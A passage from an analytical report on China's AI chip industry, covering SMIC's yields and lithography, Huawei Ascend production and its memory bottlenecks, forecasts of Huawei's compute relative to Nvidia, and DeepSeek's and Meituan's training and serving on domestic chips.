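It assumes that defects land at random across the wafer. The average number of defects on a die is then its area multiplied by the defect density, and the formula gives the chance that a die has none. SMIC's defect density is a trade secret, so suppose it is 0.3 per square centimetre:

- For a die of 400 square millimetres, or 4 square centimetres, yield is exp(−1.2), or 30%.
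- For a die of 665 square millimetres, yield is exp(−1.995), or 14%.

A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across. If we ignore the partial dies at its edge, it has room for about 106 of the large dies, of which 14 would work, or 177 of the small ones, of which 53 would work. Huawei could therefore make seven chips with two large dies each, or 26 chips with two small ones. Each of the smaller chips has only 60% as much logic area, but Huawei would still get 2.2 times as much working silicon from the wafer.

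The advantage depends heavily on the assumed defect density:

| Defects per square centimetre | Yield at 665 mm² | Yield at 400 mm² | Gain in working silicon from the smaller die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 67% | 1.3 times |
| 0.3 | 14% | 30% | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 4% | 14% | 3.8 times |

On a mature process, a designer gains little by making the dies smaller and has to spend more on joining them. Huawei's choice of smaller dies suggests that it expected many defects from SMIC. That choice may also partly explain why Huawei's product plans, as McGuire noticed, gave the 950 less processing performance than the 910C.

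Real factories usually do better than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and an AI chip contains many identical units, so the designer can switch off a faulty one and sell the rest as a slightly slower chip. SMIC has also made dies of the larger size before. Tom's Hardware gives the die of an earlier chip, the Ascend 910B, as 665.61 square millimetres and attributes it to SMIC's N+1 process. SMIC can therefore make large dies, but Huawei probably pays for a lot of wasted silicon.

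The same formula is a reason for caution in judging SMIC's AI chip production from phone teardowns. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 66% of dies the size of the Kirin 9030 would work. SMIC could therefore have a respectable business in phone chips even if most of the large dies it makes for AI are defective.

### Chinese lithography machines

SMIC still depends on ASML for its DUV machines. The Dutch government restricts some of the more advanced models, but Chinese chipmakers buy many of the others, and China provided about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. If the Netherlands stopped those sales, or stopped ASML's engineers from servicing machines already in China, SMIC would have trouble maintaining its output, let alone expanding it.

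China has started making its own immersion machines to replace ASML's. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (July 2026), identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a little-known state-owned company. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, the memory maker CXMT and another large chipmaker, Hua Hong. Reuters' single unnamed source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

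A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five, which were undergoing factory tests for 28-nanometre production. A 28-nanometre machine can in principle make 7-nanometre chips through multipatterning, as ASML's machines do at SMIC. But the finer the lines, the more accurately the machine has to place each cut and each new layer over the last. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase distinguished between building a handful of machines and building ones that stay accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of wafers. A machine that passes its 28-nanometre tests could therefore still be of little use for N+3.

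A month before the July reports, the AI Futures Project predicted that China would not make immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. The article treats the reports as an embarrassment for that forecast. Five machines under test are not commercial-scale production, but if Aishengna delivers 20 working machines in 2027, the forecast will look much too pessimistic about China.

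Chinese manufacturers are further along with simpler equipment. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), some of whose engineers joined Aishengna, says it gets over 90% of the key components in its chip-printing machines from Chinese suppliers, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). These are "dry" machines, which work without the layer of water used in immersion machines and can't print such fine patterns. They could still help SMIC by printing the coarse layers that even advanced chips have, which would free its immersion machines for the fine layers. For example, the top two layers of wiring in the Kirin 9030 have pitches of 1,920 and 4,600 nanometres.

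Chinese EUV machines are much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype but was still years from using it in production.

### What this means for the three views of the controls

McGuire expected the controls to keep SMIC at or near 7 nanometres, and so far they have. SMIC took two years to get from N+2 to N+3, which is about 22% denser but still doesn't match what TSMC was selling in 2020. The smaller Ascend dies also fit McGuire's suspicion that SMIC struggles to make large AI chips in quantity. SMIC is still improving, but the teardowns can't show whether it is doing so at a reasonable cost, which was the other part of the test. To judge that, outsiders would need to know its yield on dies of 400 square millimetres or more.

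The clearest support here for Huang's claim that restrictions push China to develop its own technology comes from the industries around SMIC. Aishengna was founded in August 2023, ten months after the general controls, with seven billion yuan of registered capital. Huawei designed its recent Kirin chips without American design software, which it can't buy. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has made SMIC license N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, so sanctions on SMIC alone will have less effect. However, most of these efforts are responses to restrictions on machines, software and foreign factories, whereas Huang objects to restrictions on selling finished chips. Aishengna would have much the same reason to build lithography machines even if China could buy every H200 it wanted from Nvidia.

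The dates partly support Mueller. SMIC ordered its EUV machine in 2018, before the United States had restricted either SMIC or Huawei, so it already meant to go well beyond 14 nanometres. SMEE dates from 2002 and grew out of a state research programme. China evidently wanted advanced chipmaking, and its own lithography machines, long before the controls. But SMIC originally planned to buy the best machine from ASML, and it learned to make 7-nanometre chips without one after the Dutch government blocked the sale.

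## How much computing power Huawei can produce

A working die from SMIC still needs memory before it becomes an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips will supply less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's chips of the same year. The main limit is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese factories can supply for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million accelerators.

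### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Epoch AI compares the two companies in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's rated speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The Ascend 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares the two chips' speeds on 16-bit numbers instead. A 910C equals about 0.8 H100-equivalents and an Ascend 950 about 0.5.

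| 2026 estimate | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips and each does nearly seven times as much, so its total is about 26 times Huawei's.

Some of the inputs are weak. The count for half of the 1.5 million chips comes from a press report of how many Huawei planned to ship, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate of smuggled memory highly speculative. But the gap between Huawei and Nvidia is so large that errors in these inputs would barely change the comparison. At the top of Epoch AI's range, Huawei reaches 6% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei made twice as many chips as the central estimate, it would reach only about 8%.

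McGuire also forecast 4% for 2026. His deliberately generous figure of 800,000 Ascends for 2025 now looks about right. Three months before he wrote, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), had put that year's production at 805,000.

H100-equivalents measure a chip's rated speed. Huawei's programming tools, called CANN, are less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so Huawei's customers probably get a smaller share of that speed in practice than Nvidia's do.

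### The 910C, 950PR and 950DT

Huawei's output in 2026 consists of three chips. The 950PR and 950DT contain the same logic die and differ mainly in their memory.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.79 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB per second |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.51 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB per second |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB per second |

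By this measure the 950 is a step backwards, largely because Huawei made its dies smaller to get more working ones from SMIC. But the 950 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, at 2,000 trillion operations per second. Many models run well at that precision, and the 950 runs them much faster than the 910C does. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 at 4-bit precision.

Huawei made two versions of the 950 because a language model answers in two stages. In the first, called *prefill*, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once. It does a lot of arithmetic with each number it fetches from memory, so slow memory does little harm. In the second, called *decode*, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to read its weights from memory again for each token. If a model has 100 GB of weights and serves a single user, a 950PR can read the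 weights 16 times a second and so write at most 16 tokens a second, while a 950DT can write up to 40. Companies serve many users at once so that each reading of the weights produces tokens for all of them, but the 950DT is still faster at decode.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, presented the two chips in a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). He said the 950PR was for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training. He called the memory in both "HBM", but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Epoch AI points to the 950PR's low memory bandwidth and to a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

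### Where the memory comes from

The next table shows Huawei's 2026 output by source of memory. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips, and the computing power is that number multiplied by the ratings above.

| Chip and memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR with LPDDR-like memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C with stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
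| 950DT with smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Chips with Chinese HBM therefore provide only about 14% of the computing power. Chips with foreign HBM provide 43%, and most of that will disappear when the stockpile runs out.

Epoch AI's estimate of the stockpile starts with about 13 million foreign stacks of 16 GB each, which Chinese companies held by the end of 2024. The rest is simple arithmetic:

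1. If Huawei received 80% of them, it had 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contain about 6.1 million stacks.
3. If one package in five fails during assembly, Huawei used up 7.6 million stacks to make them.
4. That leaves 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after the same losses.

Smuggled memory supplied about 150,000 of the chips Huawei made in 2025. That left enough memory in the stockpile for another 150,000 chips in 2026, bringing that year's total to 430,000. The total depends heavily on Huawei's share in the first step. If that share were 70% instead of 80%, the stockpile would have supported about 150,000 chips in 2026 rather than 280,000, before counting smuggled memory.

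### Why memory is scarcer than logic

SMIC appears to have room to make more Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that it could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. At the illustrative defect rate of 0.3 per square centimetre, one wafer provides enough working dies for 26 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs. Huawei's whole output for 2026 would need about 8,500 wafers a month, or a seventh of that capacity.

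HBM production is harder to expand, although China has plenty of ordinary memory. CXMT was processing more than 250,000 memory wafers a month in 2025, but according to Epoch AI, it will devote less than 9% of its capacity to HBM in 2026. To make HBM, a factory must drill thousands of tiny vertical channels through each die, fill them with metal, thin the die and stack it precisely on the others. One bad layer can ruin the stack, so if each layer succeeds 84% of the time, only about a quarter of eight-layer stacks and an eighth of twelve-layer stacks will work.

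CXMT seems to be at about that stage with HBM3E, a newer generation of the memory. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that the company has begun making it in small quantities. Only 20% to 30% of the output works, according to *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, DIGITIMES, 2026). A company with easier access to foreign memory would probably wait for better yields before starting production.

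Prices also suggest that memory is the scarce part. The price of the Ascend 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 (roughly $12,000), according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) puts the 950DT at more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), up 20% to 50% in two months. The two chips have the same logic die, but the 950DT, which has HBM, costs about three times as much.

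The higher price also makes the 950DT worse value than Epoch AI expected. At the assumed price of $20,000, it offered as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 B300. At $37,255, it offers about half as much, though a Chinese company that can't legally buy a B300 may have to pay the higher price.

Huxiu reports that Huawei's Xu said Ascend supply was far from meeting Chinese demand and urged suppliers to produce more, faster. Huawei has an interest in making its chips sound popular, but it could not easily have raised prices this much if they were sitting unsold. The shortage counts against Huang's argument in the short run, but his case is stronger over a longer period. Xu also said that, by Huawei's data, Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, and Nvidia warned investors in August that its absence was helping competitors win customers and developers.

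Memory may not be the only limit. Yu Chengdong, another senior Huawei executive, said China's advanced factories could not meet the demand for both phone chips and AI chips. Either SMIC has less spare capacity than SemiAnalysis thought, or its yields on large dies are worse than the illustrative rate.

#### What a year showed about the memory forecast

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. They expected CXMT to supply about two million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to that. The two estimates are not independent, however, because Epoch AI takes its CXMT wafer figures from SemiAnalysis.

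The forecast for total production was much too low. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out around the end of 2025, but some of it lasted into 2026. They also considered LPDDR unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them at scale. Huawei used it for prefill, and its prefill chip, the 950PR, now makes up half of the company's production.

They also calculated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026. Those chips would equal about four million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output instead of 4%. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that all of China's advanced logic capacity goes to Ascend dies and none to phones. Even half as many chips would provide more than twice the computing power of Huawei's actual output. The restrictions on HBM may therefore be holding back Chinese production more than the limits on lithography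 are at present.

### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting many of them to work as one machine, which it calls a SuperPoD. The first, the Atlas 900 A3, connects up to 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. Huawei also rents it out as CloudMatrix 384. At 0.79 H100-equivalents per chip, a full system has the rated computing power of about 300 H100s. Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72, connects 72 chips in one rack. With B200s, which ChinaTalk rates at about 2.5 H100s each, it has the computing power of about 180 H100s.

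So Huawei's system is about 1.7 times as powerful as Nvidia's, but it needs more than five times as many chips. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* counts 6,912 optical modules connecting those chips, or 18 for every Ascend. The modules turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia can use cheaper copper cables because its chips are close together.

A big, fast network reduces the time chips spend waiting for one another's results. It particularly suits *mixture-of-experts* models, which consist of many specialised parts and use only a few of them for each word. Each Ascend chip can hold a small number of these parts, and its limited speed matters less.

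Customers want these systems. Xu said in September 2025 that Huawei had deployed more than 300, and a year later TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported more than 1,000. If each has its full set of chips, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs, more than half of the 650,000 that ChinaTalk estimates China had acquired.

#### The larger SuperPoDs

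Huawei's planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD would connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets, covering about 1,000 square metres. Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection at that size. According to Epoch AI, it arranges the network in levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 and eight groups in the complete system. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but messages between distant chips share links that may be congested, so software must keep most of the traffic local. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders need to judge how well this works.

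Larger systems also break down more often. Suppose each chip and its connections have a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day. A 72-chip system would have a failure on fewer than 1% of days, while an 8,192-chip system would have one on 56% of days. Huawei claims that it has made its optical links 100 times more reliable and that its systems switch to another path within a fraction of a microsecond when a link fails. That would help with faulty links but not with faulty chips.

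The system Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (Jin, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site. The full design has eight groups of that size. Huawei has since begun to deploy Ascend 950 systems commercially, but a thousand connected chips are much easier to run than eight thousand.

Xu claimed that the full system would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin rack. That rack contains 72 chips, and Huawei's system would use 114 times as many. By Huawei's own figures, then, one Rubin has as much computing power as 17 Ascend 950DTs.

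Linking chips lets a customer use more of their combined computing power, but it doesn't increase that total. The 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would fill only 39 full-size SuperPoDs.

### The data centre at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates, mostly from satellite images, that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. Analysts look for finished buildings and for signs that the cooling towers are running, such as water vapour or the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave in the images. They then combine the cooling capacity with company statements and the specifications of the chips available at the time.

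The Horinger site's capacity grew fourfold in 14 months. One building was operating in June 2025, with 19,000 H100-equivalents. A second opened by May 2026 and a third by August, which brought the total to 81,000. Epoch AI expects another to raise it to 104,000 by the end of 2026. Horinger's current capacity is still less than a third of what McGuire gave for xAI's Colossus in late 2025.

Horinger uses Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. Even if every chip were a 910C, Huawei would need more than 100,000 of them to reach 81,000 H100-equivalents. The equipment draws 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

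The next building, due in early 2028, is to use the Ascend 950DT. Epoch AI expects it to add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, or about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The cost of each also rises, from about $79,000 to $138,000. These figures make the new chip look worse than it is, because they don't account for its faster memory or 4-bit arithmetic. But they show how much electricity and money Huawei may need to make up for smaller dies. China has abundant power, so it can supply the electricity more easily than most countries.

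### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI's main forecast estimates what Huawei could produce using only Chinese HBM. It assumes that CXMT will be processing 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, and that Huawei's share of the resulting memory will fall from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller company, will add a tenth as much as CXMT. On these assumptions, Huawei would produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

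The reason for the gap changes over those two years:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM alone | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The third row is the product of the first two. In 2026, Huawei is limited by how little HBM it has. By 2028 it should have much more, but Nvidia's chips will do far more arithmetic per gigabyte. More memory will then help Huawei less than it does now, and its weak logic dies will matter more.

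Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind in chip performance until at least 2030. SMIC's next process will add only about 20% to transistor density, so most of the improvement Huawei has promised must come from larger dies or more dies in each package, either of which would lower yield somewhat. LogicFolding won't reach the Ascend until 2030, two years after Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack much denser logic.

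#### The smaller gap in memory bandwidth

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total bandwidth at 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Those chips supply about a quarter of the bandwidth of all the Ascends Huawei will make in 2026, so its full output that year comes to between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's. Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, so being a few generations behind is less of a disadvantage.

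Huawei is far behind Nvidia as a supplier of chips for both training and running models, but the gap is somewhat smaller for running them, because generating answers depends mostly on bandwidth, where Huawei is less far behind.

#### Growth in output and distance from Nvidia

Huawei will produce more computing power in 2026 than all the 910Bs and 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count combined, which total about 700,000 H100-equivalents. It will make nearly 90% more chips than in 2025, but they will have only about 55% more computing power in total because half of them will be 950PRs, which are less powerful. Nvidia's output is growing too, so Huawei's will probably fall slightly as a percentage of Nvidia's, as McGuire forecast.

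From 2026 to 2028, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold and Nvidia's about fourfold. Nvidia would then produce 100 times as much computing power as Huawei, down from 200 times, but the absolute gap would grow from about 23 million H100-equivalents a year to almost 100 million.

Epoch AI's most optimistic calculation for 2030 assumes China will process two million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028, but half to three-quarters of what Nvidia will make in 2026 and up to 20 times Huawei's present output. America would still be well ahead, but controls meant to keep Chinese AI below a fixed level of capability would have delayed China by only a few years.

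### What could overturn the forecasts

Estimates of Huawei's 2026 output depend heavily on when Chinese HBM production starts. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches SemiAnalysis's wafer figures only at the end of each year, and that turning a wafer into a finished chip takes five months. Without these assumptions, its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese HBM would be four times as high. They matter less for later years, when production should be growing more slowly. Poor yields on HBM3E could delay the growth, and a shortage of logic or packaging would make Epoch AI's figures upper limits.

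Huawei would have to smuggle HBM on an implausible scale to come close to Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Nvidia's plans are uncertain too. It originally planned to give its Rubin Ultra chip about 1 TB of memory, but because of the worldwide shortage it is considering versions with as little as 192 GB. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. If Nvidia uses more per chip, it will get fewer chips from the same supply of HBM and its lead will shrink.

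Huawei has also changed its schedule since publishing the plans behind the forecast. In September 2026 it split the Ascend 960 into two chips and brought the training version, the 960DT, forward by three quarters, as Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 TB per second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026). Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027, Rubin, to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's, the Ascend 950. If the 960DT arrives on time with the speed Huawei promised in 2025, the ratio will be closer to nine. But each 960DT needs three times as much HBM as the smaller version of the 950DT, so the Chinese HBM that goes into 240,000 of those smaller chips would be enough for only 80,000 960DTs,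 even if it were fast enough.

The other new chip, the 960PR, could change the forecast more. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that its 4-bit performance is double what observers expected. Huawei's 2025 plan listed the 960 at 4,000 trillion operations per second, so the new figure would be about 8,000. If the chip is half as fast on 8-bit numbers, as earlier Ascends were, each one has about as much computing power as two H100s.

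Epoch AI's main forecast leaves out chips without HBM, because it saw no sign that Huawei would continue with them after the 950PR. If the 960PR also uses LPDDR-like memory, leaving them out was a mistake. A million 960PRs a year would provide two million H100-equivalents, twice what Epoch AI expects from Chinese HBM in 2028. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia and would need many more logic dies from SMIC, but it could produce more computing power without waiting for CXMT to supply HBM, at least for work that doesn't need fast memory.

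## What Chinese laboratories have done with domestic chips

Chinese laboratories have found it much easier to run finished models on domestic chips than to train new ones. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 and gave up. A year later Meituan, a food delivery company, trained a very large model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. By December 2026 DeepSeek was using the new Ascend 950 to run its models for the public. But the most advanced Chinese laboratories still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

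### What pre-training, post-training and inference demand

A laboratory begins with *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict each token in trillions of tokens of text from those before it. After each batch of text, the chips calculate how to adjust the model's parameters (its weights) and exchange the results before starting the next batch. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic and fast links between chips, because one slow chip can hold up thousands of others. Reliability matters too, because large clusters often break down and any failure can stop the run until engineers restart it from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

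*Post-training* teaches the model to follow instructions and do particular jobs. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, another program scores them, and the laboratory adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts takes most of the time, and separate groups of chips can do it independently. Fine-tuning the whole model on example answers is closer to pre-training because the chips have to keep exchanging updates.

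During inference, a model's parameters no longer change, and fast memory often matters more than fast arithmetic. A failed chip interrupts only the requests that it and its neighbours were handling.

A weak chip with good memory and immature software should therefore do best at inference and worst at pre-training.

### DeepSeek's attempt to train R2

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Olcott and Wu (2025), in *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips*, a Financial Times article that relied on unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems when it tried to train R2, the planned successor, on Ascends. By their account, Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still never completed a successful training run. It went back to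 Nvidia for training and kept working with Huawei on inference.

R2 missed its planned launch in May. One source mainly blamed the chips, while another said labelling the training data had also taken longer than expected. People in the industry complained that Chinese chips were unstable, had slow links to one another and came with inferior software, all of which hamper pre-training.

Other companies had already trained models on Ascends. The Chinese trade-press article *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (数智前线, 2026) reports that iFlytek, a Chinese speech and AI company, began working with Huawei on this in 2023. Huawei assigned several hundred people to the project, and at its peak more than 1,000 engineers worked on it at iFlytek's headquarters. So Ascends could train a large model in 2025, but customers needed a great deal of help.

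### What DeepSeek used for V4

When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, it said that it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support it. Support means that the finished model runs on the chips, but does not show which chips DeepSeek used to train it. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. But Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei's statement did not specify which stage.

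Other reports suggest that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) says that V4-Pro, the larger version, used domestic chips only for inference, and 数智前线 cites media reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia hardware. These accounts are roughly compatible if DeepSeek pre-trained the model on Nvidia chips and used Ascends for some of the later work, much of which resembles inference.

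Six weeks after the preview, a team from Huawei and several Shenzhen research institutions said it had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that the team updated all the model's parameters, which is more demanding than updating only some of them. But DeepSeek had already released the model, so the experiment doesn't show how DeepSeek made it.

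According to a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a private meeting that the company had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei Ascend accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham estimates that customers were sending and receiving 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day through DeepSeek's paid services. 16,000 Ascends could handle 3.1 to 4.8 trillion a day if they ran only V4-Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran the smaller V4 Flash. They could therefore plausibly serve DeepSeek's paying customers and do much of its post-training. The leak is not evidence that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascends.

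### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026 and said it had used domestic chips for both pre-training and inference. 数智前线 quotes the company as saying that pre-training took just over a month on more than 50,000 chips. Meituan did not name the supplier, but it said it had used Huawei's software for communication between chips, and 数智前线 reports that the cluster consisted of Huawei's Ascend chips.

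#### How much computing the training took

Engineers usually estimate the compute for a training run like this:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

To process a token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition with each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Only active parameters count, because LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the card that describes the model, gives it 1.6 trillion parameters but only about 48 billion active for each token, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. So:

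6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

If every parameter had been active for every token, the total would have been 33 times as large. The formula leaves out some work, such as comparing each token with earlier ones, so the result is a rough estimate.

Another of Meituan's figures fits this account. 杨 (2026) reports in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* that the cluster reached a steady speed of more than one trillion tokens a day. At that rate, processing 35 trillion tokens takes 35 days, and each of the 50,000 chips does about 67 trillion useful operations per second. An H100 running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed would do about 400 trillion. On that assumption, about 8,400 H100s could have done the same job in the same time.

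#### How Meituan worked around its chips

Meituan said its main bottleneck was memory, because each chip had less than the 80 GB of an Nvidia H800. That rules out the Ascend 910C and the 950, which have more. Cunningham concludes that Meituan probably used the Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB, or something similar.

The engineers designed the model and the cluster around these limits. LongCat uses only selected parts of a long text at each step, through a method that Meituan developed from one of DeepSeek's. A block of 135 billion parameters stores common token patterns, so the model can look them up instead of calculating them. Meituan divided the training work among the chips in six ways and grouped up to 48 machines into a "superpod" with fast internal links. It says the cluster's layout made pre-training about 30% faster. It also reports that training problems never forced it to go back to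 an earlier version of the model.

If the chips were 910Bs, they were designed in China, but some of their components were probably made abroad. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's memory stockpile assume that each 910B contains four foreign 16 GB stacks, for a total of 64 GB. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) lists the 910B among the chips that Huawei could make with dies it had obtained illicitly from TSMC. LongCat is therefore good evidence that a Chinese company can train a large model without Nvidia chips, but not that Chinese factories could have supplied the whole cluster.

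#### What Meituan did not disclose

Meituan published only relative improvements. According to 杨, it cut daily failures by more than 70% and raised utilization 1.5-fold, which could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 30% to 45%. Meituan did not publish the exact length of the run, how often chips failed, how much time it lost to saving and restarting, or what share of the chips' rated speed it used.

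These omissions make it hard to compare the model's cost with that of one trained on Nvidia chips. Cunningham therefore assumes that the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed while training was going well, and that training made progress for 40% to 75% of the elapsed time. Together, these assumptions give 12% to 23% of the rated speed over the whole run. In his base case, training takes about 33 days, close to what Meituan reported, but a faster chip used less efficiently would produce the same result.

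Meituan's claim also covers only the full training run and the use of the finished model. Laboratories train many small experimental models before they settle on a design, and Meituan could have done some of that work on other hardware.

### Serving V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950

DeepSeek has published much more detail about inference. On 1 December 2026 it released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950s, which already handle substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from a two-hour period. Half of requests received the first token of their answer within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then appeared at about 138 tokens per second. At that speed, a 700-token answer takes about five seconds.

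The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, but the chips did not have to process most of them. People who work with an AI agent repeatedly send much of the same material, and DeepSeek caches the earlier calculations. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that 97.2% of input tokens came from the cache, which left about 2,800 new tokens to process in an average request. It also reports that, at full load, each chip read prompts at 26,030 tokens per second excluding cached tokens and 929,600 including them. The second figure is the first divided by the 2.8% of tokens that were new, so the first is the better measure of the hardware.

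DeepSeek also calculated that each chip brings in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. The chip used here, the Ascend 950DT, reportedly sells for 250,000 yuan, so one kept that busy would earn back its price in about three months, before the costs of electricity, buildings and staff. That may help explain why Chinese companies keep buying the chip as its price rises.

The published speeds don't allow a fair comparison with Nvidia's chips because the same requests weren't run on both kinds of chip. DeepSeek's code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the company evidently expects people to keep using both Chinese and Nvidia chips.

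### Why Nvidia's lead is larger in training

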